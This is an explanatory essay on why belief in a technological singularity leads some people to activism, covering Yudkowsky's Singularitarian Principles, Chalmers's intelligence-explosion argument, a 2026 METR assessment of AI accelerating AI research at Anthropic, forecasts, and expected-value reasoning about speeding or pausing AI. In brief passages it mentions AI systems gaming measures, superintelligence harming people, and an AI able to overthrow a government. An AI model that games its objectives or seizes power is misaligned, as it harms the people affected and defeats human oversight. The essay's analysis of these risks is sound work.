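# Why belief in a technological singularity leads some people to activism

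## What singularitarian activism is

A technological singularity is a point at which technology, usually by creating greater-than-human intelligence, changes the world too fast or too deeply for present models to predict. Some people who think a singularity is possible conclude that they should do something about it, and singularitarian activism is the work they do as a result. This activism took shape on internet mailing lists in the late 1990s, among people who wanted the singularity to come soon. Similar reasoning now leads some people to campaign for a halt to advanced AI.

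Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. A superintelligence is an intelligence that far exceeds the best humans in almost every field. People who expect a singularity usually expect superintelligence to follow AGI, though they disagree about how quickly.

### Three senses of "singularity"

Writers use the word "singularity" in at least three senses. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the American AI theorist who turned the idea into a cause, distinguished them in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute.

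An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which each generation of AI makes the next one better. The phrase comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) reasoned that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better one, and so on. He opened the paper by declaring that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He also wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote Good nearly always leave out both the claim about survival and the condition about docility.

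Yudkowsky compared the strong version of the claim to a nuclear chain reaction, where the outcome depends on whether each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. At an average of 0.9, the process dies out after about ten improvements in all (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on adds up to 10). At 1.1, it keeps growing until it reaches physical limits, and the fiftieth round alone brings more than a hundred improvements. More recently, Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* treats software, chip technology and chip production as separate loops, of which the software loop has the shortest delays and might be enough by itself to cause an intelligence explosion.

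Accelerating change is a broader idea. Better tools help people make better tools, so change speeds up, and anyone who judges the next thirty years by the last thirty will expect too little change. In the strong version, progress follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters could date future inventions fairly precisely. The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized this idea in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He argued from what he called the law of accelerating returns and expected the singularity around 2045, as a period of change so rapid and deep that it would irreversibly transform human life.

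The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge used "singularity" to mean a limit on prediction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that technology would soon create entities more intelligent than people, whether through computers, networks, brain-computer interfaces or biology, and that at this point "our models must be discarded". He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Yudkowsky calls this sense the "event horizon", and he explained its strong version with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could play chess as well as Deep Blue. By the same reasoning, nobody can predict what a superhuman mind will do.

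The moderate versions of these ideas support one another, but the strong versions are contradictory, as Yudkowsky complained in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute essay. A forecaster who extends today's curves to 2099 is predicting what supposedly unpredictable minds will do, and is assuming a pace of progress that an intelligence explosion would break. Which version is right matters to a would-be activist. One person's work can hardly change the date if smooth curves fix it, and nobody can know whether to welcome a singularity if what follows is wholly unpredictable. An intelligence explosion leaves the most room for action, because a great deal could depend on who builds the first self-improving machine and how. Yudkowsky favoured this sense of the word, according to *The Singularity Wars*, an account of the rival organisations that used it.

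### How "singularitarian" came to mean an activist

Mark Plus coined the word "singularitarian" in 1991 for a person who believes in the concept of a singularity. He belonged to the Extropians, a circle of technological optimists. The philosopher Max More (2001) defined an Extropian as someone who seeks to overcome human limits, live indefinitely long and become more intelligent. When More revised the Extropian glossary at the end of 2001, it still did not include "singularitarian", which he mentioned as an obvious entry that he had not yet tried to add.

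By then Yudkowsky had taken over the word. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) announced a new mailing list for people interested in bringing about the singularity "as fast as possible". He reported that Extropians had complained that their own list had too little on what to do now, that nobody talking there had the resources to do anything, and that too many posts were poor. He therefore vetted applicants, looking for people with time, brains, influence or money. Because the movement had more brains than money, he promised to require less dedication from any millionaire who showed an interest. He also barred discussion of whether a future is desirable in principle, along with nearly all discussion of ethics, and referred people with such questions to the Extropians. The rule makes sense for a working group, but it also meant that people working to hasten the singularity had agreed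 not to argue on the list about whether they should.

Nine months later he wrote the activism into the definition. He had asked Plus for "ownership of the word", as he recalled in a passage that the editors of the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety, have preserved, and Plus had granted it. Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, defined a singularitarian as a person who thinks it would be good to build minds greater than human by means of technology, and who works to make that happen. He quoted an older definition, on which a singularitarian "advocates the idea" that technological progress will cause a singularity. That definition already contained a kind of advocacy. What Yudkowsky changed was its object, from the idea to the event. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal...*, a mailing-list post of that September, put it bluntly: "We don't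 care about the Singularity meme; we care about the Singularity itself". (A meme is an idea that spreads from person to person.)

The definition of a singularitarian came to depend very little on forecasting. Someone who thinks a singularity improbable can qualify by working to make it more likely. Certainty that it will happen is not enough without action, and Gordon Worley told newcomers in *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)* that a person can think the singularity will occur and still not be a singularitarian.

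Kurzweil loosened the word again in 2005. In a chapter headed "Ich bin ein Singularitarian", he applied it to anyone who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it means for his or her own life, which requires no activism. Other people have since used the word for anyone who predicts a singularity. According to LessWrong's *Singularitarianism*, Yudkowsky suggested (perhaps in jest) that the original activists call themselves "Elder Singularitarians". He regards everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier as obsolete, including the founding texts, and he labeled the *Principles* obsolete on his website. The *Principles* are still the fullest statement of what the early activists thought they were doing.

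### The four defining principles

Yudkowsky used four principles to define singularitarians: Singularity, Activism, Ultratechnology and Globalism. His other principles describe typical singularitarians, but someone could reject them and still be one.

The principle of Singularity concerns what a person expects to happen. Yudkowsky allowed almost any expectation, from an economic boom that ends poverty to the conversion of the whole planet into tiny computers, and he thought these differences should have little effect on how people divide their efforts. Under the principle of Ultratechnology, singularitarians must treat the singularity as a natural event that people bring about with technology.

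Activism is the principle that separates singularitarians from people who merely believe in the singularity. Yudkowsky described the singularity as a major goal, meaning one that generates new plans and actions. On his scale, a person who helps when a chance comes along scores 25%, one who looks for chances scores 50%, and one who plans on a full scale and creates opportunities scores 80%. He set the top grade for himself. In *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), he sketched a complete path to the event and announced that he intended to spend his life making it real. Because talent and time limit what people can do, he judged others by the will that would normally lead to such work, and admitted that for many singularitarians activism might consist of waiting for something to do. By this standard, a person can be an activist without having done anything yet, which makes the movement hard to count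 and its early influence easy to overstate.

Globalism requires a singularitarian to seek a singularity for everyone. Suppose a woman expects the first person to upload, or transfer their mind into a computer, to win control of everything and leave the rest of humanity behind, and she wants to be that person. Yudkowsky called such a person a "posthumanist" rather than a singularitarian because, although she is trying to cause a singularity, she wants it only for herself. He compared her with someone who wants liberty only for himself. A libertarian advocates liberty for everyone, for whatever reason, while that person might as well support a dictatorship.

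The principle requires people to be ready to share the fate of the majority, but not to be altruistic. Yudkowsky let people pursue godhood for selfish reasons if they believed that it was open to everyone else. They could believe that the first group to develop AI would control the universe, if they were willing to let a fellow singularitarian develop it. They could also believe that the singularity would exterminate humanity and go on to better things, if they expected to die as well. He made the rule strict because he feared that people with uglier aims would hijack the movement, which would then be "correctly called Nazis".

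He also doubted that the selfish scenario could happen at all. He thought forces of that size would no more distinguish between one human and another than a tidal wave would between parts of a pond. He labelled this a personal opinion about how the universe works, but it is an important assumption, because an AI that obeyed its builders would distinguish sharply between people. Globalism is also a weaker ethical safeguard than it looks. It rules out activists who want to profit at everyone else's expense, but it allows them to gamble with everyone's lives, including their own, and doesn't require them to ask the others.

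### From belief to action

None of these principles explains why a person who expects a singularity should work on it. For that the activist needs a chain of five premises:

1. A singularity is likely enough to plan for.
2. Its consequences outweigh those of other causes.
3. Its timing or its character can still change.
4. People like the activist can change it.
5. They can tell which changes are improvements.

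Activism can make sense even if a singularity is unlikely. People insure their houses against fires they do not expect, and an activist can reason the same way using expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Early singularitarians, however, were much more confident that a singularity would happen. Worley reported that all their predicted dates fell between the time of writing and about 2030.

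Comparing the singularity with other causes involves ethical judgments. Much of the importance that activists attach to a singularity comes from existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. How bad that loss would be depends on who counts. On a person-affecting view, people should judge an outcome by how it affects those who already exist or will exist whatever anyone chooses. On an impersonal view, possible future people also count, including those whose existence depends on present choices. Someone who switches between these views can change their opinion of how much haste is worth without changing any forecast. Worley described singularitarians as working only on technologies that lead to the singularity, because other advances would either stop mattering afterwards or come quickly. This goes far beyond saying that the singularity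 is important, because it implies that medicine, poverty relief and everything else are lower priorities.

Vinge had given up on preventing a singularity but still hoped people could influence its character. He argued that if a singularity can happen, it will, because every advance in automation brings such economic and military advantages that a country which forbids it only lets another get there first. But he also wrote that people start the process, as a small disturbance starts an avalanche, and that they are free to set the initial conditions. Later activists put most of their hope for influence in alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or humanity intend. Early singularitarians called this goal "Friendly AI".

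Governments and large companies may be able to influence a process that a single volunteer with a website cannot. Yudkowsky tacitly admitted this by vetting applicants, and Worley said openly that he hoped less to persuade the public than to find the few readers who could help write the first self-improving AI.

Activists also have to know what to push for. Vinge remarked that, as with avalanches, it may not be clear what the right nudge is. Yudkowsky relied heavily on this kind of uncertainty when he argued against suppressing dangerous technologies. He wrote that he could not presume to know better than the people developing them, or be sure that research on nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) was not needed to build hardware for AI. He did not apply the same doubt to his own plan to speed up AI, though such ignorance may make acceleration unsafe too.

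Someone who is 80% confident of each of the five premises, and treats them as independent, should be only about 33% confident that all five are true. Activists can reasonably reply that a one-in-three chance of doing good is enough when the stakes are large. That reply works for the premises about likelihood, importance and influence, because a person who is wrong about those has mostly wasted time. It does not work for the premise that activists can recognise an improvement. Suppose a push in the right direction does as much good as a push in the wrong direction does harm, and the activist has a probability *q* of pushing the right way. The expected benefit is then 2*q* − 1 times the benefit of a correct push. This is a fifth of that benefit at *q* = 0.6 and zero at 0.5. At 0.4 the activist should expect to do harm, and the larger the stakes that justified the effort, the greater the expected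 harm.

Believing that a singularity is coming does not commit anyone to activism. Vinge thought it close to inevitable, and said he sometimes wished he were watching it from a thousand years away instead of twenty. A believer can consistently accept even the most dramatic forecast and not become an activist if they think that money is better spent fighting malaria, that nobody can control the date, that only a few executives can, or that outsiders cannot tell help from harm.

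Changing a later premise can also reverse the direction of the work. Suppose a woman thinks that superintelligence is coming, that it matters more than anything else, that she can affect its timing, and that the first superintelligence will probably be benevolent. She has reason to hurry it along, and would today be called an accelerationist, someone who holds that advanced AI should be developed faster. If she then decides that nobody yet knows how to align such a system and that the first one would probably kill everyone, her first three beliefs give her reason to become a pause campaigner, someone who wants frontier AI development halted for a time or indefinitely. Yudkowsky went from wanting to accelerate the singularity to worrying about its safety within months of founding his institute.

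Worley took a position between these. He wanted the singularity "as soon as possible and as safely as possible", and he thought the two aims were compatible because the same research would bring the event closer and make it less dangerous. Transpolitica's later book, *The Singularity Principles*, leaves speed out of its statement of purpose and focuses on how to make a positive singularity more likely than a negative one. Activists never have to choose between speed and safety if Worley was right about the research, but if work on capability runs ahead of work on safety, people who agree about nearly everything else will disagree about which to put first.

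## Whether a singularity is likely enough to act on

Accelerationists and pause campaigners both think a singularity is likely enough to plan for. Most of them get this belief from Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. Good thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. His argument doesn't establish that date or how much each machine would improve on the last.

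### Chalmers's version of the argument

The philosopher David Chalmers took Good's argument apart to show critics exactly what they would have to deny. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His AI is roughly AGI, and his AI++ is superintelligence. The argument then runs:

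1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers concluded that there will be AI++, or superintelligence, before too long. He expected human-level AI "before long", meaning within centuries, and more capable systems "soon after", meaning within decades. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at over one half, and said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years, or before about 2040. An activist needs a stronger claim about timing, because people alive today can do very little about a superintelligence that arrives in three centuries.

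Each step also holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention. Someone campaigning to pause AI development can therefore accept the whole argument and still try to prevent a singularity.

Chalmers pointed to the brain and to evolution to show that people can build human-level AI. The brain seems to be a machine, in the sense of a system whose parts obey laws, and people should eventually be able to simulate it closely. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. These arguments assume that the brain needs nothing beyond mechanism to produce intelligence, and that evolution did not need extraordinary luck. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the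 physicist Roger Penrose had argued that no computer could reproduce human thought. Chalmers replied that his argument does not require a computer, only some artificial system that uses whatever processes the brain uses. John Searle, another philosopher, had objected that a perfect imitation of a mind might not be a mind. Chalmers set this objection aside and judged intelligence by behaviour alone, since a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood anything.

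The step from AI to AI+ requires what Chalmers called an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible. Brain emulation is not obviously extendible either, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Machine learning probably is extendible, since researchers can improve the learning algorithm and train for longer. The leading AI systems of 2026 all come from machine learning, so this step looks more plausible now than in 2010.

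The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on the proportionality thesis, which Chalmers considered the most crucial assumption in the argument. The thesis is that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the forty-ninth is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the system that started the process. Chalmers also described how the thesis might fail, with each gain half the size of the one before: 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. In that case, all the generations together add only about 21%. For the argument to work, the thesis only has to hold for some kind of system, for enough generations to reach superintelligence.

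### Kurzweil's trend argument

Kurzweil reached a similar conclusion by plotting quantities such as the amount of computation that a thousand dollars buys, finding that they had grown exponentially for about a century, and extending the curves. Those curves could continue to 2045 without any machine designing its successor, and Good's argument could be right even if chips stopped improving, provided that AI systems kept finding better algorithms. Testing Kurzweil's argument therefore requires long records of past progress and a reason to think it will continue, while testing Good's requires knowing how much better AI gets when AI does the research.

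Kurzweil also has to show that more computation brings more intelligence. Chalmers doubted that hardware trends were a good guide, because he thought software was the biggest bottleneck. But he did discuss a "speed explosion", which combines those trends with Good's feedback loop. In 1996 Yudkowsky supposed that computing speed doubles with every two years of the designers' work. Once the designers are programs running on the chips, they speed up too, so the doublings take two years, then one year, then six months, and infinitely many of them fit into four years. The laws of physics would stop the doublings well before speed became infinite. The process also works only if two years of work always doubles the speed, however advanced the chips have become.

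Exponential improvement in any one technology eventually ends. Processor clock speeds rose for decades and then almost stopped rising in the mid-2000s, when faster chips became too hot to cool. Kurzweil argued that each technology follows an S-shaped curve, and that a new one takes over when the old one levels off, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes. This fits the history of computing fairly well, but it is weaker as a forecast because it assumes that a successor will always arrive in time. That doesn't always happen in other fields, and airliners fly no faster today than they did in the 1960s.

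### Diminishing returns, bottlenecks and measurement

The philosopher David Thorstad raised several objections to the idea of an intelligence explosion in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argued that the claim that intelligence will keep growing at an accelerating rate is extraordinary, and that its defenders had not produced the evidence it requires.

One of his reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. He cited work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and others, who calculated that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than eighteen times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If AI research behaves the same way, each improvement will take more work than the one before, and progress may level off, as in Chalmers's halving series.

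Defenders can reply that the supply of researchers would also change. A company can't train eighteen times as many human experts in a year, but it can run more copies of an AI model, and better ones. An explosion is therefore possible even with diminishing returns, provided they are mild enough that research effort grows faster than the problems get harder. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky framed this as a question about the returns on "cognitive reinvestment" and treated their size as an open problem.

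Thorstad also pointed to bottlenecks, since the slowest part of a process limits the whole. In 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, discussed this limit in programming. Suppose that programmers spend half their time writing code and half on other work that every project needs. Even if AI makes the coding instantaneous, they can finish at most twice as many projects. If AI takes over all but a tenth of the work, they can finish up to ten times as many. The objection is therefore strong while people do much of the research, and weakens as their share shrinks. However, some bottlenecks have nothing to do with labour. For example, AI researchers need chips to run the experiments that test their ideas.

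Other doubts concern what "intelligence" means and how to measure it. Thorstad observed that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear improvement in what computers can do, so whether progress looks explosive depends on the measure. Chalmers conceded that for any measure on which his argument works, there is almost certainly a rescaled one on which it fails. In an account of a talk by Chalmers, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained that Chalmers had refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++.

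Chalmers's argument for a singularity can work without a general notion of intelligence. It needs only some ability that increases the power to create systems with more of that same ability, such as skill at programming or AI research. Other abilities will also increase if they are correlated with that one, which Chalmers found more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy. We therefore can't infer from an explosion in research skill that wisdom or kindness will grow at the same rate, though many activists care about the singularity because of how it might affect those qualities.

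### What METR found at Anthropic

For most of its history, the proportionality thesis could not be tested because AI did too little AI research to measure the effect. That changed in 2026, when METR spent eleven weeks investigating Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most direct evidence so far on whether AI speeds up AI research, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the investigators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

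METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the underlying estimate that progress on an index Anthropic uses to combine benchmark scores has been about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration and thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025.

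The estimate is fragile. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. The data on unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the loop behind an intelligence explosion.)

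Cotra (2026) explained in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a twofold acceleration takes far more than a twofold increase in research effort. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation. She treated a model's capability as the product of the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of its algorithms. If capability improves twice as fast while computing power grows at its old rate, the algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the pace of discovery rises only with the square root of the researchers' labour, so labour must have grown roughly four- to ninefold. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so her rough guess was tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about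 twelve times.

Cotra's calculation includes diminishing returns and a bottleneck in experiments. If it is roughly right, the obstacles Thorstad described are real, but AI added so much research labour that Anthropic accelerated anyway. This weakens the claim that such obstacles would keep AI from noticeably speeding up AI research. It also makes human-level research skill look much closer than Chalmers expected.

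For an explosion, faster progress has to produce AI that raises the pace again, and then again. A company that makes two years' progress every year, without speeding up further, doesn't meet that condition. METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from those models was low.

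The problem of measurement also remains. After the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted superintelligence by 2030, a reader, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the work in building AGI lies in turning vague goals into measures that an AI can pursue without gaming them. Patel (November 2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, replied that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He added that advances tend to spread. Researchers invented the transformer, for example, to improve translation, and it is now the design behind language models. His reply makes it plausible that AI can get better at AI research by pursuing higher scores. It is less convincing about everything else that people want from a superintelligence, and Patel himself remarked that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems,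 among the hardest in mathematics, but can't be his video editor.

### Forecasts and their record

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts within a week of METR's report. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down a great deal. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

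They started from METR's numbers. If progress runs at 1.9 times its old rate, and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, or about 0.7, then AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.7 times the old rate. They then tried several methods, some of which simply extend recent curves, as Kurzweil did. These methods put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between early 2027 and mid-2028. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all the recent data come from one company and the METR report influenced the forecasters more than any other source.

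In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published on 27 November, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%, meaning one that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put it at around 20%. He doubted that AI systems with a fixed supply of chips could keep improving themselves through many orders of magnitude before the process stalled. Though Erdil was the more sceptical, his median date for full automation was still 2040, at the edge of the period in which Chalmers would have been surprised to see human-level AI. Both agreed that society needs a workable plan in either case. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, was more worried about the short term. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he estimated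 a one in three chance, without a slowdown, of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year.

Forecasts of this kind have a poor record. Good's date passed in 2000. Yudkowsky predicted in 1996 that a singularity would come by 2021, and his *Plan to Singularity* aimed for 2010. The end of Vinge's range and Kurzweil's date for human-level AI are both about four years away. The significance of a missed date depends on how the forecaster arrived at it. Yudkowsky extrapolated from hardware and later disowned both the estimate and the argument, so his miss counts mainly against hardware extrapolation. Still, several decades of predictions that were too early are a reason to distrust anyone who is sure a singularity will come next year.

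Forecasters have also recently underestimated AI progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra wrote that in January she had predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. The best model at the time managed five-hour tasks. By early March a new one had reached an estimated twelve hours, with an interval of about 5 to 66, and she already considered her forecast much too conservative. The AI Futures Project's most aggressive model had assigned less than a 4% chance to the speed-up the project later inferred from METR's report. Earlier in the year, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. These shifts suggest that the dates deserve wide margins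 on both sides, and they don't support the idea that a singularity is too remote to consider.

### How high the probability must be

Chalmers wrote that if there is "even a small chance" of a singularity, people would do well to think about what form it might take and whether they can influence it. Thinking is cheap, however, and a career is expensive. A course of action is worth taking, in terms of expected value, if

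*p* × *B* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that a singularity comes, *B* is the good that the work would do if it came, and *C* is the good that the person gives up by not doing something else. The probability has to exceed *C* divided by *B*. This simple version assumes that the work achieves nothing if no singularity comes and never does harm.

Suppose a nurse counts the good she does in a year of nursing as one unit, and she has forty working years left. If she took a month off to study the singularity and help her hospital prepare for rapid change, she would give up about 0.08 units, and she guesses that her month's work would do 4 units of good if a singularity came. If she gave her whole career to the singularity, she would give up 40 units and do perhaps 400 units of good if it came. The career would require giving up 480 times as much as the month but would do only 100 times as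 much good, because she would do the most useful things first.

| Chance of a singularity | Expected good from a month (cost 0.08) | Expected good from a career (cost 40) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2 | 20 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 80 |
| 50% | 2 | 200 |

At a 5% probability, the expected benefit of the month is more than twice what the nurse gives up, while that of the career is only half. The month is worthwhile above about 2%, and the career above 10%. On these numbers, she would make the same choice at 20% as at 50%, so she doesn't need to settle the dispute between Erdil and Kokotajlo, but she does need to know whether the probability is closer to 20% or to 5%.

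Her guess about *B* matters even more. If a career's work would do only 60 units of good, the probability would have to exceed 67%, and Erdil's estimate would fall far short. If it would do 4,000 units, a 1% chance would be enough. Informed estimates of the probability of an explosion before 2029 now differ by a factor of two or three, while estimates of how much good one person can do may differ by a factor of a thousand. The cost matters too. Someone whose present job does half as much good as nursing needs only half the probability to justify leaving it. (Multiplying a minute probability by a vast benefit raises further problems, but 5% is not minute.)

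The nurse can also begin with the month and decide about the rest later, which makes sense when forecasts shift as much as they did in 2026. How long she can wait depends on which forecast is right. If Erdil's median of 2040 is right, she has time to retrain and then work for a decade. If Kokotajlo is right about 2027, a forty-year career was never possible, and she should compare the month with what else she could do before the end of next year.

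## Reasons to hasten it

Someone who thinks a singularity is likely enough to plan for still has to decide whether it should come sooner or later. Yudkowsky's *Principles* gives four arguments for hastening it: people are dying while they wait for it, a terrible weapon may arrive first, delay would only postpone the same choice, and greater minds would understand morality better than people do. Accelerationists and people at AI companies have since made versions of all four.

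### The daily death toll

Yudkowsky used the word "Apotheosis" for the best possible outcome, which was endless growth for every human being in intelligence, strength of personality and length of life. He contrasted it with a world in which 150,000 people die every day, and said he was working to end death, poverty, torture and every other evil permanently. With its steps written out, his argument for haste is:

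1. About 150,000 people die each day, and many more suffer.
2. A singularity could end death and suffering.
3. The sooner it comes, the fewer people will die or suffer first.
4. So people should bring it about as soon as they can.

Much of the appeal of hastening the singularity comes from the number of lives it could save. If a thousand activists brought a good singularity forward by a month, they would save up to 4.5 million lives, or 4,500 each, which is probably more than most doctors save in a career. If only half of those deaths are preventable, and the singularity has only a 20% chance of going well, each activist can still expect to save 450 people.

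The argument therefore holds even under quite pessimistic estimates of the benefits. It is much weaker if working faster lowers the chance of success. Yudkowsky wrote of his hopes that "It's not a promise", and he accepted that superintelligences might have no reason to be fond of people and might break them up for their atoms. If hurrying makes that even slightly more likely, the activist has to weigh the extra deaths against the lives saved.

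The benefit of hastening it also depends on what is slowing medicine down. New drugs have to go through clinical trials, and researchers have to find patients for them. A fixed delay like this doesn't weaken the argument, because if cures always take five years to reach people, a superintelligence that arrives a month earlier still brings them a month earlier. But if hospitals and factories won't be ready until 2040 regardless, nobody gains from having the superintelligence in 2030 instead of 2031. Many of the 150,000 die of diseases that doctors already know how to prevent, such as measles and malaria. A superintelligence might make care cheap enough for everyone, but that depends on who controls it as well as on what it can discover.

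In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which Fortune (2023) quoted, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". A day later, Fortune (2023) published objections from a writer who doubted that anyone was seriously calling for a slowdown of AI in medicine and pointed out that AI could also end lives.

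Andreessen is partly right. A pause on frontier models could exempt specialised medical software, but it would delay any cure that needs a more general system. But if the resulting deaths are "murder", as he says, then anyone who fails to prevent a preventable death is a murderer, including an investor who funds a dating app instead of malaria nets. And if he counts deaths caused by delay, he also has to count those that would result from developing AI too quickly.

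Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts most of the humanitarian case but still wants AI to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He nevertheless concluded that companies must improve their models more slowly, so that work on preventing the risks can keep up.

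His earlier essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) gives a reason why someone who cares about the benefits of AI might not work on speeding it up. He argued that market forces drive the basic technology and that many of the benefits seem inevitable unless the risks derail everything, while people's actions can greatly change the risks. If that is right, one more person who wants cures will probably do more good by making AI safer than by making it arrive sooner. The argument would have been weaker in 2000, when hardly anyone was trying to build AGI and a few extra researchers might have made it arrive noticeably sooner.

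### Saving others and saving oneself

People can want a singularity soon because strangers are dying or because they don't want to die themselves. Yudkowsky gave both altruistic and personal reasons. He wanted to heal the planet, and he also mentioned that all four of his grandparents were alive and that he wanted them to stay alive.

The personal motive is common among people with influence over AI. According to Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology*, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, was one of 25 people who signed up in 2018 with a company that planned to preserve their brains for later uploading. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) recounts an interview in which the investor Peter Thiel hesitated for some time when asked whether the human race should survive. He eventually said yes, then added that he wanted technology to transform people radically and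 make them immortal.

A selfish motive can change how much risk a person should accept, though it does not make their argument wrong. Suppose that a superintelligence built in five years would have a 20% chance of killing everyone, that one built in thirty years would have a 5% chance, and that either would end ageing if it went well. A man of 75 and his ten-year-old granddaughter agree on all of this, and both want to live. He will probably live to see the early one but almost certainly not the late one, so for his own sake he should want speed. She can expect to live to see either, so she should want to wait.

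An altruist has to consider the interests of everyone, young and old, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom tried to do in a 2026 calculation. Someone who speeds up AI development mainly to save his own life exposes younger people to a risk from which they gain much less than he does.

### A superweapon or a superintelligence

Yudkowsky believed that nanotechnology would inevitably lead to a very short war across the whole planet, and he treated its arrival as a deadline for AI. Under the principle of Solidarity, he argued that somebody will sooner or later create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that people can choose only which comes first. He preferred superintelligence because it can have a conscience, while a superweapon destroys blindly. He concluded that anyone who wants humanity to survive should try to get superintelligence first, and he called this the survivalist reason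 to be a singularitarian.

The nanotechnological war has not happened, so the deadline was at least much later than he feared. The same argument can be made about other dangers. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of opinions about AI risk, lists six chains of reasoning from five speakers that conclude that superintelligence would save humanity from threats such as nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and climate change.

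How much haste this justifies depends on how large those threats are. Suppose that, without superintelligence, humanity has a 0.2% chance each year of destroying itself. Getting superintelligence ten years earlier then removes at most about two percentage points of risk. That is a large benefit, but haste is worthwhile only if it raises the risk from AI by less than two points. Yudkowsky thought the alternative was almost certain ruin, so he could accept far more extra risk from AI than someone who thinks nuclear war is unlikely in any given decade.

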